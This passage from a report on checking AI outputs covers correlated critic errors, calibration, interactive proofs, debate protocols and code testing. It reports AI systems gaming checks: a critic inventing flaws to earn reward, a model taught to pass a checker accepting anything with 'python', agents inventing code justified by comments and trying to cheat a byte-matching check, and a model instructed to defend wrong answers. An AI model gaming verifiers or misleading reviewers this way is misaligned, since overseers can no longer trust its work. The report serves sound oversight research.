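*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the critics' false acceptance rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With both rates at 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.3, the result is 0.04 + 0.048 = 0.088, more than twice the 0.04 for independent critics.

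For three or more critics, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to tell how often all of them accept a wrong output. Suppose there are four equally common wrong outputs. All three critics accept the first, and only one critic accepts each of the other three, a different critic each time. Every critic then accepts half of the wrong outputs, and every pair jointly accepts a quarter, as if the critics were independent. But all three jointly accept a quarter as well, when independence would predict an eighth. Chen proves in general that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails at once.

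Chen also measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.1. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form, but all of them failed on ten when they had to write their own answers. Models that all fail may still give different wrong answers, so these rates do not directly measure how often a panel would accept a wrong answer.

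Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

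The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of such items. The items were chosen to vary in how much people disagreed about them, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, this disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

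Majority voting can do worse than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

Choosing critics from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models with downloadable weights to judge whether statements were true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 13.3 percent of the time on average. Individual error rates would account for 9.3 points of this if the models erred independently, and correlation between their errors added the other 4.0.

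The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. For a pair of critics, then, accuracy matters more than diversity. As a panel grows, individual error rates contribute less, shrinking towards zero, and any shared blind spot accounts for a growing share of the remaining error.

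Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two critics each accept both statements, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of shared error.

Agreement between critics cannot alone establish that they are reliable, however often they agree. If two critics accept a statement and reject its opposite, their verdicts look the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

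Huang and colleagues report results for a panel that must be unanimous. A model checked each proof as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and any reported error led to rejection. For GPT-5-mini on 1,000 competition proofs, the false acceptance rate fell from about 34 percent with a single check to 18 percent, while the false rejection rate rose from 8 to 15 percent. An error in one place falls within at most three of the checks, and three independent checks that each missed 34 percent of errors would let only 4 percent through. The comparison is rough because checking a quarter of a proof differs from checking the whole. Still, requiring unanimity nearly halved false acceptances, though the reduction was far smaller than independent checks would give.

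### Checking an argument step by step

Another kind of chain assigns a critic to each step of a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of containing an error that its critic misses. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one missed error remains is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. For this to fall to 1 percent, the chance per step would have to be about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low rate would take about 300,000 trials without a missed error.

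Shared mistakes make a panel of critics less reliable, because every critic looks at the same output, but along an argument they help by concentrating the errors in fewer arguments. Suppose arguments have 1,000 steps and contain one undetected error on average. If the errors never occur together, every argument contains exactly one. If instead an argument has errors either at every step or at none, only 0.1 percent of arguments are affected.

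False rejections accumulate too, as they did for the 30-step solutions. If each correct step has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being rejected, a correct argument of 1,000 steps passes 37 percent of the time.

Dividing an argument into steps can still make each check easier, since a critic may judge one inference more reliably than a hundred pages. But a proof by cases may omit a case even if every step is valid, so someone must also check that the steps together prove the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

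The length of an argument matters unless the check of each step is exact. If the check never passes a wrong step, it will reject any argument that contains one, however long the argument is.

### Critics that check critics

A second critic can check the work of the first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the developers rewarded a critic for predicting the scores. But the critic could still earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The mathematicians therefore graded a set of critiques as well, and the developers used these grades to train a second critic, the "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Its verdict then became part of the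 first critic's reward.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the critic for scoring well with this same meta-verifier, so part of the rise could reflect critiques that earn higher scores without being more accurate.

In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced the human scoring. The model wrote several critiques of each proof, each with a score, and further runs of the model checked every critique that reported a flaw. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no flaw was confirmed, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say the results agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no error rate.

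The second stage of this procedure examines only objections. It can remove false ones, but it cannot find a flaw that every critique missed, and it increases false acceptances when it dismisses a genuine objection. The procedure guards against false acceptances by using many critiques, but one model writes them all, so adding more won't catch a flaw that the model consistently overlooks.

For the hardest problems, the final model revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 checks by the same model. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. They judged the solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad complete, and gave 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This is good evidence that many such checks can select correct proofs of competition problems. These results don't bound the chance that a particular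 wrong proof passes, especially if a generator has trained against the same critic for longer.

A third critic could check the meta-verifier, and a fourth could check the third. If each stage can only reject what the previous one passed, the arithmetic is the same as for a panel, and an error that every stage misses survives. The chain has to end somewhere, and for DeepSeekMath-V2 it ends with the mathematicians who provided the original labels and graded the final proofs. Their work supports an average guarantee for proofs like the ones they saw. A chain can also end with a mechanical check. Otherwise it ends with a critic that nobody has checked, which becomes part of the trusted base.

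### Error rates calibrated on labelled outputs

A defender of critics can reply that a panel can still offer a useful guarantee if we treat it as a single checker and measure its errors on outputs that experts have labelled right or wrong. The critics need not be independent, because the measurement already includes errors from any blind spots they share.

Suppose the panel accepts 300 labelled outputs, sampled independently from those the generator produces in use, and three of them are wrong. The measured error rate is 1 percent, and with 95 percent confidence the true rate among accepted outputs is below about 2.6 percent. If that is too high, the user can raise the score required for acceptance, which means withholding more outputs. A user who tests several thresholds on the same data needs a somewhat wider margin, because one of them may look good by luck.

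Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that provides this type of guarantee. With high probability, it keeps the error rate on the cases a system chooses to answer below a chosen limit, for new cases from the same distribution. Later methods extend the idea to AI agents, using labelled or reference data to decide when to raise an alarm or release an answer. These mathematical guarantees may be what an organization needs if it processes many similar documents.

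Selective acceptance can work well in practice. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend its answer to a multiple-choice question while another challenged the weakest part of the argument. They counted an answer as reliable if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it. By this test, a pair of Claude models accepted 77 percent of answers to difficult graduate science questions, and 84.2 percent of those were correct. A pair of GPT models accepted 43 percent, and 97.6 percent of those were correct. These measured rates have no confidence limits, but a user could calibrate such a system as described above.

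On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, the answers accepted by some weaker pairings were no more accurate than the others, or were even less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to critics that lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Calibrating a threshold on the science questions would not have revealed this problem.

A change in question difficulty can break the calibration even if the critics' error rates stay the same. With *f* = 0.0203 and *t* = 0.59, about 3 percent of accepted outputs are wrong when the generator is right half the time. The share rises to 24 percent when the generator is right one time in ten, and to 77 percent when it is right one time in a hundred. Someone who calibrates on routine questions and then uses the system on research problems could see the share rise from 3 to 77 percent.

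The guarantee also fails if the generator changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the critics find harder to detect. Retrying until an output passes changes which outputs are accepted, because hard problems get more chances to produce a false acceptance. Training the generator on the critics' verdicts pushes it towards outputs that they wrongly accept. Recalibrating after each change helps, provided the new sample comes from the system exactly as people will use it, including the retries.

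Errors in the labels are another difficulty. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected. In ten of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Such grading mistakes make a critic seem less accurate than it is, though they can also make it seem more accurate when it misses the same flaw as the graders.

One safeguard is to keep checking a random sample of the outputs that the panel accepts during deployment. The sample reflects the current generator and mix of tasks, so it reveals gradual changes. This works best for errors that are common enough to appear in a sample and mild enough to correct afterwards. It offers little protection against a generator that behaves well until one output matters a great deal.

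Someone must also be able to label the sample, which is easy for a timetable. For a long argument that no expert can follow, there may be no trustworthy labels to calibrate on. Zhang and colleagues avoid calibration by deriving their bound from the structure of the task, as with the random choice among the timetable's requirements. This bound holds for each false claim separately and needs no labelled outputs, but someone has to prove it for each kind of task.

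## Protocols with a proven bound on error

Repeating a check that misses half of all errors can still guarantee at most a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong output, provided that no wrong output can pass every time. In all the protocols that achieve this, the checker draws its own random numbers after the output is fixed.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose an AI system multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and reports the product *C*. Repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. Rusins Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. The checker draws a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*. The check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, and a correct *C* always passes.

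Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the system reports 51 in place of 50, the four possible draws give these results:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

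At least half of all draws of *r* expose the error in any wrong *C*. Let *D* be the difference *AB* − *C*, and suppose its entry in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Fix every entry of *r* except the *k*th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of *Dr* by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong *C* therefore passes 20 independent draws with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For *n* = 1,000, the 20 draws take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing *AB*.

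The draws are independent because the checker makes each one afresh and *C* cannot change in response. Repeated runs of an AI critic may all miss the same error, but for matrices the proof rules out any error that repeated checks would consistently miss.

The guarantee fails if the generator can predict the draws. If *r* were predictably (1, 0), for example, the generator could put any values in the second column of *C* and still pass the check. The random numbers are therefore part of the trusted base, as is exact arithmetic, since rounding can make a correct product fail. A generator that submits 1,000 wrong products still has less than a 0.1 percent chance of getting any of them accepted.

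### Questioning a stronger prover

Interactive proofs use the same kind of randomness to let a weak verifier question a powerful prover that it does not trust. One of them, the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, lets a verifier confirm an enormous sum without adding it up. A small case is to count the settings of three yes-or-no switches that satisfy "(*x*₁ or *x*₂) and *x*₃". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the polynomial

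*g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The count is the sum of *g* over all eight settings, which is 3. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

Suppose the prover claims that the count is 5. In the first round it must sum *g* over the four settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃, leaving *x*₁ as a variable, and send the resulting polynomial. The correct polynomial is *x*₁ + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the verifier would notice the mismatch with the claimed 5. To pass this check, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 3*x*₁ + 1, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5.

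The verifier does not know the correct polynomial. It draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for *x*₁. The prover must now defend the claim that the remaining sum, with *x*₁ = 7, is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, when the true value is 8. The claimed and correct polynomials are different straight lines, which can agree at no more than one point, in this case *x*₁ = 0, so only one of the 101 possible draws would have made the prover's next claim true.

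The second and third rounds treat *x*₂ and *x*₃ in the same way. No sum is left, so the verifier computes *g* itself at the three random numbers. The verifier accepts a false count with probability at most 3/101. With 50 variables the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds and one evaluation of *g*. If the prime is around 2 × 10¹⁸ and no variable appears with a power above 3, the error probability is below one in 10¹⁶.

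In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that methods like this let a verifier with a modest amount of time check any computation that needs a modest amount of memory, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. But the prover may need unrealistic computing power to answer the questions. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later designed *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less. Their method suits computations that divide into many parallel parts, because the number of rounds grows with the longest chain of dependent steps.

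Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training AI models to act as the prover. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then convinces a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. In a simple case, finding the greatest common divisor, the proof is a single message. A model that outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can give −3 and 7 as its proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of the inputs must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so none can be larger than 21.

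Because the verifier is sound against every prover, developers can reward a model for convincing it without teaching the model to get wrong answers accepted. Training against the checker that accepted anything containing "python" did teach a model to do this. Completeness holds only on average, because a trained model may fail to prove some of its correct answers. The larger restriction is that the task must already have a known interactive proof.

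### Debate before a human judge

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates *g* at numbers such as 7, 58 and 90, which are not settings of any switch. It can do this because *g* has a formula. A lawyer can judge whether a clause is ambiguous, but that judgement has no known formula, so the verifier cannot evaluate it at 58. Complexity theorists call a source of answers without a known formula an *oracle*. Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, so it offers no direct way to check work whose correctness depends on human judgement.

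A second model can fill this gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) considers a model that drafts long legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft. In the paper's protocol, one debater writes out its full reasoning in steps simple enough for a person to judge, and its opponent names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human about it if necessary, which is much easier than checking the whole argument.

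No objection to correct reasoning succeeds, while incorrect reasoning contains at least one wrong step, which an opponent can find by redoing the work. Under the theorem, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of *T* steps, honest debating takes roughly *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows.

This version treats human judgement as fixed, but people disagree. In a second version, the first debater states how likely a person is to answer yes at each step, and the judge polls people about a disputed estimate. The honest side then wins with probability at least 60 percent, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The theorem requires the result to be fairly insensitive to individual judgements: if every judgement's probability shifts by at most *x*, the probability of the final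 result may shift by at most *Kx*. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*². *K* is small for an average of many opinions but large for a question such as whether an odd number of people said yes, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the written proof, the judge takes 192*d*² ln 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K*. For *K* = 1 that comes to about 20 million human answers on one disputed step, which is too many to be practical. The proof uses constants chosen for convenience, and a version checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones, so a practical protocol might need far fewer answers.

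Both versions assume that one debater is honest and able to find the flaw, that debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that those judgements define what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. People judge debates only during training. In use, the second model acts as an AI critic, and the system accepts the first model's output unless the critic objects. A flaw that both models miss therefore goes undetected, and the proven bound covers the critic only if training produced the honest strategy.

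### Arguments that hide their flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. Recursive debate reduces this work by having the first debater split its claim into a few subclaims. The opponent challenges one, and the debate continues with that subclaim alone. However, a dishonest debater can win by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can tell which is false, even if both sides know that one must be. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments with debate.

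In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the opponent, now called the estimator, give each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

Suppose the prover offers 1,000 subclaims, all necessary to its conclusion, and exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 99.9 percent probability of being true. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, yet together they imply one expected error, so the conclusion has no support and the estimator wins without finding the false subclaim.

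The theorem guarantees that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. It also guarantees that an honest prover wins against any estimator if it can find a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An estimator that gives each step a 99.9 percent probability would defeat a correct argument with 1,000 essential steps as easily as an incorrect one. The protocol cannot distinguish the two, so it loses some completeness. In software, a stable argument might consist of many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them has little effect on the conclusion.

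The soundness guarantee is weaker than for Freivalds' test. It is an average guarantee, under which a successful protocol correctly answers almost all questions drawn from a fixed distribution. The proof also constructs the estimator by repeated play against a prover whose strategy is already fixed, so a new prover needs a new estimator. The bound also depends on the proof being correct. An earlier version of the main theorem, which had been public for some time, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

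### One prover and a few spot checks

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask when a single untrusted prover is enough for a computation that consults an oracle (people or a database). Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that one prover is not always enough, because the verifier has to check every oracle reply if the answer depends on all of them being right.

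Many computations are *ε-robust*, meaning that their output stays the same when up to a share *ε* of the oracle's replies are wrong. The prover carries out the whole computation and records each question with its reply. It commits to this record by sending the verifier a short digital fingerprint of it, then uses a cryptographic protocol to show that the recorded replies lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle the same questions.

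With *ε* = 0.01, the verifier checks 200 replies, even if the computation used a million. If more than 1 percent of the record is wrong, all 200 draws miss the errors with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If less than 1 percent is wrong, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. Robustness removes the weakness of random checks on a timetable, where a single conflict among 200 requirements was enough to spoil the result. Allowing for the cryptography, Chen and colleagues prove that a false result passes with probability at most one half. Repeating the protocol 20 times with fresh draws would bring this below one in a million and would require 4,000 judgements.

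The cryptographic version is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Another version is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds, and more human judgements when later questions depend on earlier replies. In a third result, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, like *g* in the sum-check example, and one query is enough. A database can be encoded this way, but someone trustworthy must then be able to evaluate the encoding at any point.

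Whether human judgement meets the robustness condition depends on the question. Chen and colleagues argue that it should, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn means little. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people. But their example is a contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad passage out of 1,000 makes the right answer "no". The computation is then robust only for *ε* below 1/1,000, and the verifier would have to ask more than 2,000 questions. Asking five people about each passage does not help, because the wrong replies might all concern the same passage. The method is better suited to conclusions that depend on the evidence as a whole, such as whether most of a large set of customer complaints concern billing, as long as the share is not close to half.

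### Checkers that make mistakes

In the theorems so far, the verifier carries out each check perfectly. People do not, and the 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues on human review of AI claims allows for that. Their *effective verifier assumption* uses two numbers for each round. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, whatever the model says and whatever happened earlier. The person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*, again whatever happened earlier. The chance that a false claim passes the round is then at most

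*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, a failure ends the review, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 20. A false claim has at most a *q̄* chance of each pass, so its expected score never exceeds 1. If the score had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, its expected value would be above 1, so the person accepts a false claim with probability at most 5 percent.

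Reviewer mistakes reduce completeness more than soundness. With a perfect reviewer, five passes of Freivalds' test are enough to accept a product. If the reviewer performs each check correctly 90 percent of the time, *q̄* is 0.55 and acceptance takes six passes, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

Several small checks can catch errors more reliably than one thorough check. Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks with one direct multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices. They assume that a person gets the long multiplication right 93.8 percent of the time and does much better on the short checks. Under these assumptions, the bound on false acceptance is 6.2 percent for the full multiplication and 3.3 percent for the five short checks. The assumed reliability figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured them in people.

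A reviewer can pursue suspicious details without losing the guarantee, as long as each round has a fixed probability of running a random check with a proven bound and the prover does not know which questions come from that check. The reviewer may well find errors by asking other questions, but those questions do not improve the bound.

### A language model as the verifier

*Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, Sedoc and colleagues' method for selecting reliable answers, copies this arrangement with two language models. The prover supports its answer with three to five claims, which the verifier can challenge for up to 12 rounds. As with a chain of critics, if a false answer's chance of surviving each round were proven to be at most *q*, its chance of surviving *T* rounds would be at most *q*^*T*. Sedoc and colleagues based the design on this bound but did not claim that it holds for their models.

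The bound does not apply here, however good the verifier is. It depends on the number of rounds that actually take place, and this verifier may accept at once, so a limit of 12 rounds does not guarantee 12 checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the graduate science questions, dialogues averaged 1.7 challenge rounds.

Zhang and colleagues later sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. An answer counts as accepted here only if the prover never changed it.

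| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| Graduate science | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Graduate science | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
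| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right, and more rounds of the same kind would not have changed that. The stronger GPT and Gemini pair did much better overall, but on the exam's 25 engineering questions, the answers it accepted were right less often than those it did not accept.

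Even on the science questions, the rate varied widely for one pair of models, Sonnet and Haiku. The figures that Sedoc and colleagues published in May imply that Haiku accepted about 24 of 46 wrong answers, and about 13 of 40 when it was instructed to challenge every answer at least once. In the September table, it accepted 7 of 47. The observed rate thus ranges from 15 to 52 percent for the same two models and the same 198 questions, whereas an effective verifier needs a value of *q* that holds for every claim and every prover.

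Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to deliberately defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 of these defenses, and 18 of 198 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are lower than for Sonnet's ordinary mistakes, probably because this test included all the easy questions, where a wrong answer is easy to spot. The test covered only two instructions to one model, and a prover trained to persuade Haiku might succeed much more often.

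So the experiments do not support the assumption. They could not have established it anyway, because measured acceptance rates apply only to the provers tested.

### Step verifiers that learn from their mistakes

A learned critic can have a proven bound under a different kind of assumption. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that read an argument step by step. After each verdict, an expert tells them where the first faulty step was. The bound limits a verifier's total mistakes over any sequence of arguments, including one from a generator that adapts to the verifier, so it does not depend on a fixed distribution as calibration does.

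The bounds hold if the verifier is choosing among a known class of candidate rules and one of them always agrees with the expert. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. A cautious learner accepts a step only if every remaining candidate would accept it. The correct rule is always among them, so the learner never accepts a wrong step. Each time it rejects a correct step, the expert's correction eliminates at least one candidate, so it can make up to 999 false rejections. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most nine mistakes in total, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them, but some of these mistakes may be false acceptances.

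Balcan and colleagues find the best possible trade-off between these extremes. The user sets a limit on false acceptances, and the learner minimizes false rejections within that limit. In some classes, permitting one more false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. They also prove that a good enough step verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one. If the generator has a small chance of producing a correct next step, the system can sample until the verifier accepts one, and the rate of wrong arguments then depends mainly on the verifier's false acceptances.

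A verifier that learns only from recorded sessions between the generator and an expert can make many more false acceptances than one that trains on the arguments its own verdicts lead to. When the verifier wrongly rejects a step, the generator may continue in a way that never appeared in the recordings and make a kind of error the verifier hasn't seen.

For a neural network that judges proofs or plans, nobody knows whether any setting of its parameters always agrees with the expert. If none does, the mistake bound no longer holds, and setting the budget for false acceptances to zero cannot prevent them.

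## What passing executable tests shows

Someone checking code can run it, which provides evidence that someone checking a contract or plan cannot get. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected value, a required property, or another program's output. If the result fails a correct test, the program has a fault, and anyone can rerun the test to confirm it. A pass shows only that the program gave an acceptable result for that input.

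### A wrong function that passes its tests

This Python function should report whether a year is a leap year. It checks whether the year is divisible by four.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the tests expect "yes" for 1996, 2000 and 2024, and "no" for 2023. The function passes all four, but it wrongly returns "yes" for 1900. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. The function lacks this rule but still passes the test for 2000, which looks like a check of it.

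This fault affects three years in every 400. Other faults are much rarer, and when a program passes every random test, the results can only give an upper bound on its failure rate, which the rule of three can be used to calculate. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed a later test after passing their first 200.

The table shows how likely several kinds of test are to expose the leap-year fault.

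| Kind of test | What the result must match | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The four examples | Expected answers | 0% |
| Property-based, one random run of 400 years | Exactly 97 leap years | 100% |
| Fuzzing, any number of random years | No crash | 0% |
| Differential, 100 random years | A correct calendar program | 53% |
| Exhaustive, every year from 1601 to 2000 | A correct calendar program | 100% |

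In *property-based testing*, a tool generates random inputs and checks that the outputs follow a general rule, so nobody has to work out the expected answer for each input. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, so this rule catches the faulty function, which always counts 100. But a function that placed every leap year one year late would also count 97 and pass. Property-based testing gives a bounded guarantee if, as with Freivalds' test, every wrong program violates the property on at least a known share of inputs. For most programs nobody can prove a minimum share, since a program may be wrong on only one input in a billion.

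*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes, hangs and memory errors. It is good at finding security flaws and needs no expected answers, but without them it can't detect an answer that is merely wrong. It also can't show that a program never crashes unless it tries every possible input.

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* uses it to test AI models on large projects. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the outputs must match exactly, including on tests the model never saw. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one for a rarely used command that changes date annotations. This would put the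 failure rate below about 0.24 percent with 95 percent confidence only if the tests were a random sample of how people use gotree. Tests picked to cover the program's commands don't support that calculation. Differential testing is sound if it covers every input and the reference program is correct. If the reference has a bug, a program must reproduce that bug to pass the tests that trigger it.

*Exhaustive testing* tries every possible input, and gives an exact guarantee if the expected answers are right. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take 72 minutes to test at a million per second. A function of two such numbers would take about 585,000 years at the same rate, so larger input spaces need a proof that covers all inputs. The inputs must also include everything that can affect the result. A function that reads the clock may give the right answer for every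 argument today and still fail tomorrow.

### Matching a program byte for byte

For one kind of task, a checker can compare two programs without running either. Hobbyists reconstruct the source code of old video games by writing C code, compiling it with the original compiler and settings, and comparing the result with the published game. They call this *matching decompilation*. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* reported that AI agents were finishing projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years. The comparison gives a pass or fail result, so an agent can work for hours without a person grading anything.

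If every byte matches, the two programs consist of the same machine instructions and data, so they behave identically on every input when run under the same conditions. This holds even if the compiler has bugs, because only its output has to match. But the specification is the original game, including its bugs, so a match doesn't show that the game was free of errors. It also doesn't show that the new source code will behave the same way with a different compiler, or that it resembles what the original programmers wrote, since many different texts compile to the same bytes. The source code can even contain raw machine instructions copied from the game, which would match without reconstructing anything.

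The check is also strict. Code that behaves exactly like the original still fails if it compiles to different instructions.

A partial match gives no such guarantee. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis (2026) describes reconstructing the Nintendo 64 game Snowboard Kids 2 with Claude and a tool that tried millions of small changes to raise the percentage of matching code. Such a change could raise the percentage by deleting a function call that the original contained. Claude tended to treat these changes as clues and build on them, and Lewis eventually removed the tool. In an earlier passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lewis says a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written, which cannot be determined by comparing bytes.

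*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a similar project that began without an exact check. Three agents reconstructed a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80 percent of the game, and their version started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. The reviewer had accepted these departures from the original because comments in the code gave reasons for them.

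Heumann then added a check that automatically compared each function with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99 percent of the functions were present and 83 percent matched byte for byte. The guarantee covers only the matching functions, and even these may call others that are still wrong.

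### How often passing code is wrong

Most new software has no original to match, so people judge AI-written code mainly by ordinary tests. The best-studied tests belong to *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from problems that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. An AI agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change, or *patch*. The patch must pass tests that the old code failed, which check that it solves the problem, and tests that the old code passed, which check that it has not broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness.

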